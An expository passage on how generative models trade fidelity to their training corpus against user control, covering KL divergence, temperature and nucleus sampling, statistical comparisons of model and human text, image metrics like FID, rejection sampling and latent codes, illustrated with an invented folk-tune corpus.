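# Matching a training corpus while giving users control over what a generative model produces

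## What does it mean to match a corpus, and what does it mean to control output?

A generative model is a computer program that trains on a large collection of examples, called a corpus, and produces new examples of the same kind, such as sentences, photographs or melodies. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on the methods behind most image generators, gives the field two goals: samples that nobody can tell from real data, and fine-grained control over the output. These goals can conflict, and explaining exactly how requires some definitions from probability.

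A generative model is a probability distribution from which one can draw samples. Lu (2026) explains this with pictures of horses in the textbook *Generative Models*. There are many plausible pictures of a horse and no single best one. Some are more likely than others, and the model has to learn the whole range with its probabilities. Generating a picture then means drawing a sample from that distribution. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, also define a language model as a probability distribution, in this case over strings of symbols. Sampling is called unconditional when the model is given no information about what the user wants.

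An invented corpus of 1,000 folk tunes can illustrate the arithmetic. Each tune is in a major or minor key and is either fast or slow.

| | Fast | Slow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| Minor | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Total | 640 | 360 | 1,000 |

Key and tempo go together here: three major tunes in four are fast, but only one minor tune in five.

### How a model draws a sample

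A language model builds a text out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, including a special one that ends the text. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) describes sampling as drawing one token from those probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating until the end token is drawn. The probability of a whole text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. For example, a model might write a tune's key, then its tempo, then its notes. If it writes "minor" with probability 0.2 and, after "minor", writes "slow" with probability 0.8, then 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 of its tunes are minor and slow, which matches the 160 in 1,000 in the corpus.

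Users often reshape the token probabilities before drawing, which changes the distribution. They usually do this with temperature, a number T that raises each probability to the power 1/T before rescaling. Temperatures below 1 favour tokens that were already probable, as *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them* (2025) notes. At T = 0.5, the probabilities of 0.8 for major and 0.2 for minor become 0.64 and 0.04 before rescaling, and the share of minor tunes drops from 20% to about 6%. Nucleus sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, just enough to cover a chosen portion of the probability. If that portion is 75%, "major" covers it alone and no minor tune ever appears. *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity* (2021) notes that plain token-by-token drawing, called "unconditional sampling" here, gives samples from the model's own distribution, while nucleus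 sampling does not.

A diffusion model, the usual kind for images, starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) defines it as a chain of steps that learns to undo a gradual process of adding noise. The procedure is easiest to follow in flow matching, a close relative described in *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026). During training, the program blends a picture from the corpus with random noise in a random proportion. A neural network sees only the blend and has to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the picture. Many pairs of noise and picture could have produced the same blend, so the best available prediction is the average of their directions. To generate a picture, the program starts from fresh noise, takes a small step in the predicted direction, and repeats with a new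 prediction each time until no noise remains. If training has gone perfectly, the generated pictures follow the distribution of the data, as *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) explains. Lu points out that recent hybrids mix the token-by-token and noise-to-data approaches. The definitions below apply to either approach.

### What training aims at

The standard training principle is maximum likelihood: among all the settings a model could have, choose those that make the corpus most probable. For the folk tunes, let the model assign probabilities a, b, c and d to the four kinds (major fast, major slow, minor fast, minor slow). The average log-probability of a tune in the corpus is then

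0.6 ln a + 0.2 ln b + 0.04 ln c + 0.16 ln d.

A model that gives each of the four kinds a probability of 0.25 scores −1.386. A model that uses the corpus's own shares scores −1.050, the highest possible score. Moving a little probability from one kind to another raises the score whenever the receiving kind has a higher ratio of corpus share to model probability, so the score is highest when that ratio is the same for all four kinds. Since the corpus shares and the model's probabilities each sum to one, they must then be equal.

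The gap between the two scores, 0.336, is a KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), the most common measure of how far one distribution lies from another. For distributions p and q,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise. Take just two outcomes, minor and major, with corpus shares of 0.2 and 0.8, and a model that plays minor tunes half as often as it should, with probability 0.1. The divergence of the corpus from the model is

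0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.139 − 0.094 = 0.044 nats.

Swapping the two distributions gives 0.037, so the order matters. It matters much more as the minor tunes disappear.

| Model's share of minor tunes | D(corpus‖model) | D(model‖corpus) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.044 | 0.037 |
| 1% | 0.429 | 0.181 |
| 0% | infinite | 0.223 |

If the KL divergence takes the corpus as its first argument, the penalty for leaving out something the corpus contains has no upper limit, but if it takes the model first, dropping every minor tune adds less than a quarter of a nat.

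Maximum likelihood minimizes the divergence with the corpus first, D(corpus‖model). The average log-probability the model assigns to the corpus equals minus the corpus's entropy (a measure of its variety, here 1.050 nats) minus this divergence. The model does not affect the entropy, so raising the likelihood lowers the divergence by the same amount. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to generative adversarial networks, calls the equivalence exact, and *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* (2023) states the corresponding result for language models in terms of cross-entropy with the training data. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* points out that this training pushes a model to leave some probability wherever the data has any, as the table's last row shows.

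Lu treats the corpus as a practical stand-in for an unknown distribution behind it, and the aim is to match that distribution with new samples. At the level of whole tunes, the model that gives the corpus itself the highest likelihood would play each of the 1,000 tunes with probability 0.001 and never play anything else. Copying is also a danger in practice. Pachet, Roy and Carré (2020), in *Assisted music creation with Flow Machines*, look back on a project that built tools for composing in a given style, largely with Markov chains, which choose each note based on the few notes before it. Basing each note on more of the preceding notes improved the imitation but also produced large verbatim copies of the corpus, so the team devised a constraint that forbids long copied passages. For the four kinds of folk tune, the difference between the corpus and the distribution behind it hardly matters,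 since even the rarest kind has 40 examples.

### Three senses of matching

A model matches its corpus in the strict sense, called a full match here, when both distributions give the same probability to every kind of tune and to every tune within each kind. Nobody can check this directly for texts or images because there are far too many possible outputs, so people compare summary statistics. *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity* uses several for text, including how word frequency falls with rank, how the number of distinct words grows with text length, and how long documents are. It also warns that agreement on a single statistic, such as a mean, is only weak evidence that two distributions are the same.

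The folk tunes show how weak a test it is to match each attribute separately. A second model could get the share of minor tunes right (20%) and the share of fast tunes right (64%) but pick key and tempo independently. Out of 1,000 tunes, it would produce about 512 that are major and fast, 288 major and slow, 128 minor and fast, and 72 minor and slow. Separate counts of keys and tempos would match the corpus, but 64% of the model's minor tunes would be fast, compared with 20% in the corpus.

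This model does not match the corpus within each kind of output. The total KL divergence is the divergence between the shares of the kinds, plus the average divergence within each kind, weighted by the kind's share of the corpus. Here the model's shares of major and minor tunes match those of the corpus, so the first term is zero. The major tunes contribute 0.8 × 0.028 = 0.022 nats and the minor tunes 0.2 × 0.406 = 0.081, for a total of 0.103. The minor tunes account for almost four fifths of the divergence, although they make up only one fifth of the corpus.

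Researchers who evaluate image generators ran into the same problem. Their standard score, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares only the means and covariances of features that a neural network extracts from real and generated images. *On the Evaluation of Conditional GANs* (2019) constructs two sets of paired numbers in which the second number has the same overall distribution in both sets. But among pairs whose first number is close to 1, the spread of the second number differs markedly between the sets, and a score computed only from the second number cannot detect this difference.

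Benny, Galanti and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Metrics for Conditional Image Generation*, argue the point with two distributions, each containing two classes of points on rings. The rings have radii 1 and 3 in the first distribution and 1.5 and 2.5 in the second. They give the FID between the distributions as zero, which is slightly wrong for equal-sized classes because they average standard deviations instead of variances. Changing the second distribution's radii to 2 and about 2.45 would fix the example. Their remedy, which is still sound, is to score the distribution within each class separately from the differences between classes.

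A model can also match the corpus within each key but get the proportion of keys wrong. Suppose half of its tunes are minor, unlike in the corpus, but four in five of its minor tunes are slow and three in four of its major tunes are fast, as in the corpus. This model fails both the match on key and the full match.

### Attributes and control

An attribute is a property that an output has or lacks, such as being in a minor key, or has to some degree, such as tempo in beats per minute. The base rate of an attribute is the share of the model's unconditional samples that have it. This can differ from the share of the corpus that has it, but the two are equal if the model matches the corpus perfectly.

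In the general form given by Re and colleagues, one assigns a number to every possible string (1 if it has the attribute, 0 if not) and takes the average under the model. Since nobody can sum over all strings, one estimates the average by drawing samples and counting. With a thousand draws from a faithful folk-tune model, the estimated base rate of minor tunes is 20%, give or take 1.3 percentage points. Rare attributes are harder to estimate, because if one output in 10,000 has the attribute, a thousand draws will contain no example about nine times in ten. Re and colleagues list the probability of a harmful output among the quantities people need to estimate, and their methods are meant to give more precise estimates from the same samples.

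Control means changing which outputs are likely so as to suit a request. The request can be pointwise, meaning that each output has to meet it, or distributional, meaning that it applies to the whole set of outputs. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) gives an example that combines the two, in which every text must be about sports (pointwise) and half of the texts must mention a female character (distributional).

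Khalifa and colleagues express both kinds of requirement as averages, 1.0 when every text must be about sports and 0.5 when half must have female characters. The two differ in how easily a listener can detect a failure. If the listener has asked for only minor tunes, one major tune is proof. If the listener has asked for half minor, three major tunes in a row are weak evidence, since that happens one time in eight by chance. Khalifa and colleagues also require the controlled model to stay as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the original model, because systems optimized only for a score often drift into incoherent text.

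A base model is a model that developers have trained only to imitate its corpus. Post-training is the further training they do, with instructions, human preferences or numerical rewards, to turn it into a product. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues say that in most cases a base model's samples fall short of the quality people want, so further steering or training is common practice for images as well as text. "Faithful" can therefore mean close to the corpus or close to the base model, and the two agree only as far as the base model matches the corpus.

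### The apparent conflict

Music researchers met this difficulty early. Pachet and colleagues describe how easily a Markov chain imitates a style. It estimates from the corpus how likely each note is to follow another, then generates a melody by choosing each note at random according to those probabilities. The same simplicity makes it hard to meet even ordinary requests, such as a melody that ends on the note it began with or lasts a fixed time, because these depend on more than the transitions between neighbouring notes.

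With the folk tunes, even a simple request for a key conflicts with matching the corpus. A model that fully matches the corpus plays a minor tune one time in five, whatever the listener wants, and a fast minor tune one time in twenty-five. Any device that gives the listener a minor tune every time fails to match the corpus's share of minor tunes, so it can't match the corpus fully. It could still match the corpus within minor tunes by playing four slow ones for every fast one.

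## How closely do generated samples match human-made data?

Researchers can compare novels or photographs only through summary statistics, so how closely generated samples appear to match human-made data depends heavily on which statistics they choose. For text, the oldest tests count words.

### Word counts and long-range order

Under Zipf's law, the frequency of the r-th most common word in a long text is roughly proportional to 1/r^s, with s close to 1, so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common. Under Heaps' law, the number of different words grows as a power of the text's length, with an exponent below 1, because new words appear less and less often. Long-range correlation, unlike these two laws, concerns the order of words. In novels, rare words come in clusters, and the resemblance between distant stretches of text fades slowly, as a power of the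 distance between them.

Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2017), in *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?*, tested all three on a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design that was common before today's language models. They trained it on 4.1 million characters of Shakespeare and used it to generate 2 million characters. The frequencies of single words and word pairs were almost identical to Shakespeare's, and the vocabulary grew only slightly faster than in Shakespeare. To test long-range order, they recorded the gaps between occurrences of rare words and measured how strongly each gap correlated with later ones. In Shakespeare the correlation declined slowly and was still visible about 1,000 gaps later, but in the network's text it was near zero at every distance. This may be partly because the network's context was limited to 128 characters.

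### Why passing a Zipf test proves little

Word frequencies in random typing also follow a power law like Zipf's. Suppose someone hits 26 letter keys and a space bar at random, each with probability 1/27, and counts each string of letters between two spaces as a word. Each extra letter makes a particular word 27 times less likely and multiplies the number of possible words by 26. Frequency therefore falls by a factor of 27 each time rank grows by a factor of about 26, which gives an exponent of ln 27 / ln 26, or about 1.01.

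Berman (2025), in *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models*, works out the consequences in full, including a long tail of words that occur only once, as in real books. In a million random keystrokes, each one-letter word appears about 51 times and each two-letter word about twice, while a given three-letter word has about a 7% chance of appearing. Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii found a similar pattern in their network before training it. Its output roughly followed a power law, with steps because words of equal length were about equally common.

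Random typing fails the test of Heaps' law because it keeps producing new words at nearly the same rate. Shuffling the words of *Oliver Twist* produces a text that passes the tests of both Zipf's law and Heaps' law, since every word's frequency stays the same and the vocabulary still grows, on average, as Heaps' law predicts. In *"Genlangs" and Zipf's Law*, Diamond (2023) had ChatGPT make up three languages and found that their word frequencies also followed Zipf's law closely.

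### Temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling

The match also depends on the sampling method. Suppose a model assigns four possible next notes in a tune probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The table shows how these probabilities change under temperature sampling, nucleus sampling and top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most probable notes. With a nucleus threshold of 0.9, the third note stays because the first two have a combined probability of only 0.80.

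| Setting | Note 1 | Note 2 | Note 3 | Note 4 | D(model‖setting) | D(setting‖model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.685 | 0.247 | 0.062 | 0.007 | 0.134 | 0.099 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.379 | 0.294 | 0.208 | 0.120 | 0.053 | 0.061 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | infinite | 0.223 |
| Nucleus, 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.316 | 0.158 | 0 | infinite | 0.051 |

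Every setting except plain sampling departs from the distribution the model learned, and the departures accumulate. If nucleus sampling kept 95% of the probability at every step, as it does at this one, only 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, of the 100-note tunes that plain sampling produces would contain no excluded note, and nucleus sampling could not produce the other 99.4%.

These settings control randomness and don't let a user request an attribute. Someone who wants the fourth note can only raise the temperature, which also makes the third note more likely and never raises the fourth note's probability above 25%. The settings can change attributes, but only as a side effect. A low temperature, for example, makes minor tunes rarer because it favours whatever was already likely.

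In theory, lowering the temperature shifts probability from rare words to common ones. *Mirostat* (2020), which proposes a method for keeping generated text at a chosen level of predictability, assumes that a model's word probabilities follow Zipf's law with exponent s. Sampling at temperature T then changes the exponent to s/T. If s = 1, the tenth-ranked word is a tenth as likely as the first, and lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes it a hundredth as likely.

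In *Natural Language Statistical Features of LSTM-generated Texts*, Lippi, Montemurro and colleagues (2018) looked for the temperature at which generated text is closest to human-written text. They trained an LSTM on eighteen works by Charles Dickens, more than 24 million characters, and sampled from it at temperatures from 0.1 to 3.0. The Zipf and Heaps exponents matched those of Dickens's text at temperatures between 0.8 and 0.9. The entropy matched at about 0.9, and an estimate of the KL divergence, averaged over both directions, was lowest near 1. At 0.1 the network repeated "I had no sooner said that" over and over, and at 3.0 it produced strings of random characters.

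If the network had learned Dickens's distribution perfectly, a temperature of exactly 1 would have been best on every measure. An optimum slightly below 1 suggests that the network gave unlikely words somewhat too much probability. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced nucleus sampling, similarly found that plain sampling used rare words slightly too often, though it came closest to human word frequencies, followed by nucleus sampling. The paper also measured how much a model's texts overlap with one another. Nucleus thresholds from 0.9 to just below 1 gave about as much overlap as human texts have, while common temperature and top-k settings made the texts too similar. A setting that alters the model's probabilities can therefore bring its output closer to the corpus if it happens to offset an error in the model.

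Lippi and colleagues judged the long-range order of generated text more favourably than Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii did. They turned the text into a series of numbers, one per character, and measured how its fluctuations grew over stretches of 100 to 10,000 characters. At temperatures between 0.5 and 1.0, the network's text came close to Dickens on this measure. Markov models, which chose each character based on the preceding 2 to 12, came close on word frequencies, but their fluctuations resembled those of shuffled text. The two teams used different statistics and corpora of very different sizes, so the results need not conflict. When the network could learn from only 10 characters back at a time during training, the long-range correlations in its text fell sharply. With 1,000 characters, they moved closer to those of real text.

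The same experiments measured the longest passage each model copied verbatim from Dickens. It was 125 characters for a 12-character Markov model and between 40 and 60 for the LSTM at moderate temperatures. *Oliver Twist* itself shares a 45-character passage with five other Dickens novels, so the LSTM's longest copied passages were about as long as an overlap among Dickens's own books.

Newer designs still have trouble matching human text over long distances. In *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them*, Nikolay Mikhaylovskiy had two small modern language models continue the opening of *Moby-Dick*. Below a temperature of about 0.8 the text got stuck in loops, and at high temperatures it became gibberish. Between 0.7 and 1.0, correlations between words faded slowly, as they do in human writing, but only up to about 2,000 words, and no temperature gave a clear match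 over 6,000 words.

### Grammar and style in current models

Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training corpus, so outsiders can't repeat the Shakespeare or Dickens comparison on these models. Researchers instead compare model text with other human writing, usually by giving the model the start of a human text to continue. This tests how well a model can imitate a particular writer, and only indirectly how well it matches its corpus.

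In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues began with 12,000 English texts in six genres, from academic writing to television scripts. They gave each of six models about 500 words of a text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with what the human author wrote next. They counted 66 features of grammar and vocabulary. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility") at 5.3 times the human rate. It used nouns built from verbs and adjectives, such as "development", at 2.1 times the human rate, and the word "tapestry" at 155 times the human rate.

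Four of the six models were base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3. The base versions used most features at close to human rates, while the post-trained versions shifted towards dense, noun-heavy prose regardless of genre. Since the two versions in each pair share the same original training, this is good evidence that post-training causes much of the difference. Larger models came no closer to human writing than smaller ones.

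Even the base models did not fully match human writing. A classifier that weighs each feature separately distinguished their text from human text with about 75% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. For the other models, its accuracy was well over 90%. A second classifier, which can also use combinations of features, did much better on the base models. The folk tunes showed the same weakness when keys and tempos each appeared in the right proportions but in the wrong combinations.

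Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) found a similar pattern with British texts in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*. They placed the output of 16 models on six scales of style, such as narrative versus non-narrative. Because human authors also vary within a text, they measured each model's shift against the difference between two successive parts of the same human text. The base version of Llama 3.1 shifted about as little as the human authors did. Most models, though, moved in the same direction on several scales, for instance by spelling out references that human writers left to context. In Czech, the best model scored about as badly as the worst models in English.

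Milička and colleagues found no systematic effect of temperature on style, even between 0 and 1, which fits the view that temperature is a poor way to control attributes. Instructions had a much larger effect. Replacing a short request to continue the text with ChatGPT's long standard instructions changed GPT-3.5's style so much that it was closer to the style of newer models than to its own style under the short request. Post-training can also make a model less responsive to examples in its prompt.

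Studies of other kinds of writing also find systematic differences. Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, found them in the sentence structures of six models writing in the style of the *New York Times*. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports an experiment in which essays that people wrote with a language model contained 50% fewer pronouns and 33% more adjectives than essays they wrote alone.

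### Repetition, from phrases to whole novels

Compression gives a different ranking of base and post-trained models. The program gzip shortens a file by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier ones, so text with more repetition shrinks further. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) applied gzip to the texts that Reinhart and colleagues had collected. Among documents of nearly equal length, model text shrank more on average. The gap widened with length, since the compressibility of human texts levelled off after about 20 sentences while that of model texts kept rising.

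On this measure, the post-trained Llama models were closer to human writing than the base models, likely because base models sometimes get stuck in loops. Reinhart and colleagues mention a document in which a base model repeated the name Deborah 308 times. Such repetitive text compresses extremely well, even though each sentence in it can have ordinary grammar. Whether post-training moves a model towards human text or away from it therefore depends on the statistic.

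The compression gap also depends on the setting. Hadad and colleagues compared 9,279 Wikipedia articles with the versions in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that a language model rewrites. A clear gap opened at around 50 sentences and narrowed towards 500, probably because the model had mostly rewritten the beginnings of articles. Among short social media posts, those by AI agents were slightly less compressible than those by people.

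Another way to measure repetition is the type/token ratio, the number of different items divided by the total number. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) computes it for single words and for phrases in two pairs of corpora. The first pair has 8 million words of human text and 8 million words of model text. The second compares the opening of *The Education of Henry Adams*, a classic American autobiography, with a 2022 "memoir" by ChatGPT of about the same length.

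| Corpus | Different single words | Different four-word phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Human, 8 million words | 1.5% | 88.7% |
| Model, 8 million words | 0.6% | 68.8% |
| *The Education of Henry Adams* | 15.1% | 98.9% |
| ChatGPT memoir | 7.4% | 75.6% |

Adams almost never repeats a four-word phrase, while the ChatGPT memoir uses "as an AI" 110 times. Massaro notes that the frequency curves look similar for single words but differ more as the phrases get longer, so a Zipf test on words alone would miss most of the difference. The comparison is weaker because the memoir comes from a model that is now four years old. The large model corpus also comes from giving the same set of prompts to several models, and reusing prompts would reduce variety in human writing too.

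The evidence is most mixed on vocabulary. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) compared human and model text in nine datasets, eight of which contained model rewrites of human documents. Model text consistently had less variety among rare words. *Human vs. LLM Creativity* found the opposite for one group of creative texts. On a measure of how long a text can run before its words become repetitive, model texts averaged 191 and human texts 97. Hadad and colleagues may have part of the explanation, since they found that GPT models used a fairly rich vocabulary in highly regular patterns.

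The most recent evidence on very long texts comes from *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2026), by one of the researchers behind the Shakespeare experiment. She collected 100 stories from each of four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and matched each set with 100 human-written books of similar length, up to about 600,000 characters. She then counted how many strings of each length occur more than once. For example, "banana" contains five two-letter strings (ba, an, na, an, na) but only three different ones, so two are repeats. From these counts she estimated how fast the variety of strings grows with their length.

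The average growth rate in human books stayed about the same regardless of length. In model text, it rose from the older, smaller models to the newer ones, and GPT-5's rate was well above the human rate. Tanaka-Ishii reads this as a sign that models return less often to material from earlier in the text. The newer models also wrote longer stories, but length alone can't explain the trend, because human books of the same lengths don't show it. GPT-5 matched the human average on a cruder measure, the length of the longest string that occurs twice, though its stories varied less from one to the next. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5, but the trend up to GPT-5 gives no reason to assume that capability alone closes the gap.

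### How researchers score images

Image researchers usually reduce the comparison to one or two numbers. Most of these rely on Inception, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories and supplies the features for the FID. If m and C are the mean and covariance of those features, with r for real and g for generated images, then

FID = |m_r − m_g|² + tr( C_r + C_g − 2(C_r C_g)^(1/2) ),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a single feature with standard deviation s, this becomes (m_r − m_g)² + (s_r − s_g)². Lower is better.

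Suppose the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the real images. A generator scores 0.25 if it has the right spread but a mean that is off by 0.5, and also if it has the right mean but only half the spread. FID thus combines errors in how images look with loss of variety, and it can worsen under strong guidance, which pushes images towards a label, even when each image looks better. It can also miss errors. If half the real images have a feature value of −1 and half have +1, a generator whose values follow a bell curve around 0 with the same spread gets a perfect score, although most of its images fall where there are no real ones.

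The Inception Score uses the network's category probabilities instead. It compares the probabilities for each image, p(y|x), with their average over all generated images, p(y):

IS = exp( average over x of D( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ).

The score is high when the network assigns each generated image to one category with high probability and the generated images are spread evenly over the categories. The calculation doesn't use the real images.

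Precision and recall measure quality and variety separately. Precision is the share of generated images that lie close to real ones, and recall is the share of real images that lie close to generated ones. In a common version, "close" means within a ball that is centred on an image and reaches its k-th nearest neighbour in the same set. A corpus of 80% horses and 20% zebras shows how the measures differ, using idealized values and assuming the network knows only these two categories and never confuses them.

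| Generator | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the corpus | 1.65 | 100% | 100% |
| Varied images, half horses and half zebras | 2.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Varied horses, no zebras | 1.00 | 100% | 80% |
| One horse image and one zebra image, repeated equally | 2.00 | 100% | 0% |

The Inception Score ranks the faithful generator below one with the wrong proportions, and below one that makes only two pictures. Precision and recall detect the missing zebras and the missing variety, but not the wrong proportions, so the half-and-half generator gets perfect scores on both. FID would usually detect the wrong proportions, because they shift the average features. None of the measures detects copying. A generator that reproduced its training images exactly would get a perfect FID, precision and recall against those images.

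## Why does unconditional sampling give a user no handle on attributes?

A generator that matched its corpus perfectly would still not let a user ask for a zebra rather than a horse. Its only input is random noise and the rest of the computation is fixed, so the noise determines which animal appears. The user doesn't choose the noise or know what a particular noise sample would produce. Over many runs, about 20% of the outputs are zebras, matching their share of the corpus.

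In *Generative Visual Prompt*, Wu, Motamed and colleagues (2022) say a main limitation of image generators trained without labels is that it is unclear how to sample from a specific region of what the model can produce. They add that such models tend to reproduce the imbalances of their training data. Khalifa and colleagues measured a large imbalance in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, after training it further on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. Only about 7% of the biographies it wrote were about women, and 1.5% were about scientists. They cite an estimate that 18.6% of English Wikipedia biographies are about women. The share of biographies about women may therefore be less than half as large in the model's output as in the corpus, although some of the gap could come from their use of nucleus sampling or from their detecting gender by counting pronouns.

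### Drawing until an output fits

One workaround is rejection sampling, which means drawing samples repeatedly and discarding those that don't fit. An early version was used for the *Illiac Suite*, a computer-generated piece from 1956. According to Pachet and colleagues, its makers combined a simple Markov chain with "generate-and-test" methods to satisfy their rules.

Rejection sampling is exact. Let P(x) be the model's probability of producing x, and p the base rate of the attribute. An output x that has the attribute can be the first one accepted on the first draw, or on the second after one failure, and so on. Its total probability is

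P(x) × [1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …] = P(x) / p.

The conditional target is the model's own distribution, restricted to outputs that meet the request and rescaled to sum to one. For example, if someone discards every major tune from the output of a faithful folk-tune model, four out of five of the remaining tunes are slow, the same proportion as among the minor tunes in the corpus.

A user who samples until an output has the desired attribute needs 1/p draws on average, where p is the probability that a single output has it. For minor tunes, that is only five draws. Khalifa and colleagues report the frequencies of nine words in GPT-2's output, for experiments with 25-token samples, and five of these frequencies illustrate how fast the number of draws rises as the attribute becomes rarer.

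| Required word | Share of samples | Average draws needed | Draws for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 0.007 | 143 | 430 |
| Canada | 0.002 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Paris | 0.0005 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Vampire | 0.00009 | 11,100 | 33,300 |
| amusing | 0.00006 | 16,700 | 49,900 |

The last column is about three times the average because the wait varies so much. Rejection sampling sets no limit on the wait, unlike choosing the best of a fixed number of candidates. A user also can't easily tell a rare attribute from an impossible one. After 1,000 failures in a row, a user can conclude with 95% confidence only that the base rate is below about 0.3%.

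Khalifa and colleagues carried out such a run for the word "amazing". They drew a million samples from GPT-2 in about 48 hours and kept 4,600, or 0.46%. This is several times the 0.1% they list for the word elsewhere, possibly because the samples were longer and gave the word more chances to appear. The run took about 38 seconds per kept sample. At the same speed, finding one sample containing "Vampire" would take about half an hour. Faster hardware would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the number of samples needed.

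When requirements are independent, the average number of draws needed to meet them all is the product of the averages for each one. If "US" and "Vampire" occurred independently, one sample in 1.6 million would contain both, and finding one at that speed would take a little over three days. Even if half of all samples meet each requirement, meeting ten independent requirements takes 1,024 draws on average, and meeting twenty takes more than a million.

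When attributes are related, multiplying their base rates gives the wrong estimate of how many draws a user needs. The estimate for a fast minor tune is about 8 draws, but the true figure is 25 because minor tunes are rarely fast. A slow minor tune takes about 6 draws instead of the estimated 14.

A request about a whole collection can require far more sampling if the user accepts or discards entire collections. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) considers collections of strings in which one symbol must occur an exact number of times. The expected number of collections drawn grows exponentially with the gap between that number and the usual count. If someone wants exactly half of a set of folk tunes to be minor, this takes 38 sets on average with ten tunes per set, about 490 with twenty, and about 62 billion with a hundred. Sorting single tunes takes far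 fewer draws. For a set of a hundred, the user can keep the first fifty minor and the first fifty major tunes and shuffle them, which takes about 250 draws of single tunes and gives sets with the same distribution.

Computer code and other strictly structured texts are hard to generate even when the prompt specifies what the user wants. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) prompted a post-trained Llama model to write test files for a database program, and only 2 of 500 samples followed the required grammar. With so few successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.4%.

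Some of this waste is avoidable. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) records dead ends and removes their probability from later draws. Its example is a grammar that allows only sums of the digits 0 and 1, such as 1+0+1. If the model writes "0++", no continuation can make the text valid, so the program can rule out every text that begins this way. That removes 9% of the model's probability. The grammar also forbids starting with "+" or "2", or following a 0 directly with a 1. Ruling out all such beginnings at the same time removes about 64%. The remaining texts keep their relative probabilities, so accepted samples still follow the conditional target exactly.

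In some of their tests on code, a simpler method that stored only the failures it had encountered still rejected over 99% of samples after 1,000 draws, while their method's rejection rate fell to between 70% and 95% after 100 draws. Their method works best when a program can detect early that a text can no longer meet the constraint. This is possible with a grammar, but usually not with a required word such as "Vampire", because almost any beginning could still lead to it.

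Rejection sampling is also only as accurate as the test that decides which outputs to keep. Searching for a word is easy, but recognising a minor key or a cheerful mood takes a listener or a classifier, and both make mistakes. If one output in 1,000 has the attribute, and a classifier accepts all of these but also 1% of the others, then about 10 in every 11 accepted outputs lack the attribute.

### Seeds and latent codes

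Users have limited control over the noise through the seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its random numbers. The same seed produces the same noise and, with the same model and settings, normally the same output. If seed 42 gives a minor tune, it will give that tune again. But the noise from seed 43 is unrelated, so a user can't predict its output from seed 42's. Searching for a suitable seed is therefore rejection sampling and takes 1/p seeds on average, where p is the probability that an output has the desired attribute.

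The noise is a more promising means of control. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator is trained against a second network, which is trained to detect its fakes. The generator's noise input is a list of numbers, often 512 of them, called a latent code. *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) notes that researchers have long observed images changing smoothly as the code changes. Ideally, each number would control one attribute, and a model with this property is called disentangled.

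*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that unlabelled data cannot guarantee a separate control for each attribute. The simplest case has two latent numbers, z₁ and z₂, drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose model A plays a minor tune whenever z₁ is below −0.84, which happens 20% of the time, and the tune lasts 60 + 10z₂ seconds. Key and length are then independent, because z₁ controls only the key and z₂ controls only the length.

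Now turn the axes by 45 degrees. Model B also draws two independent numbers from the same bell curve, u₁ and u₂, but before it plays anything it computes

z₁ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2,

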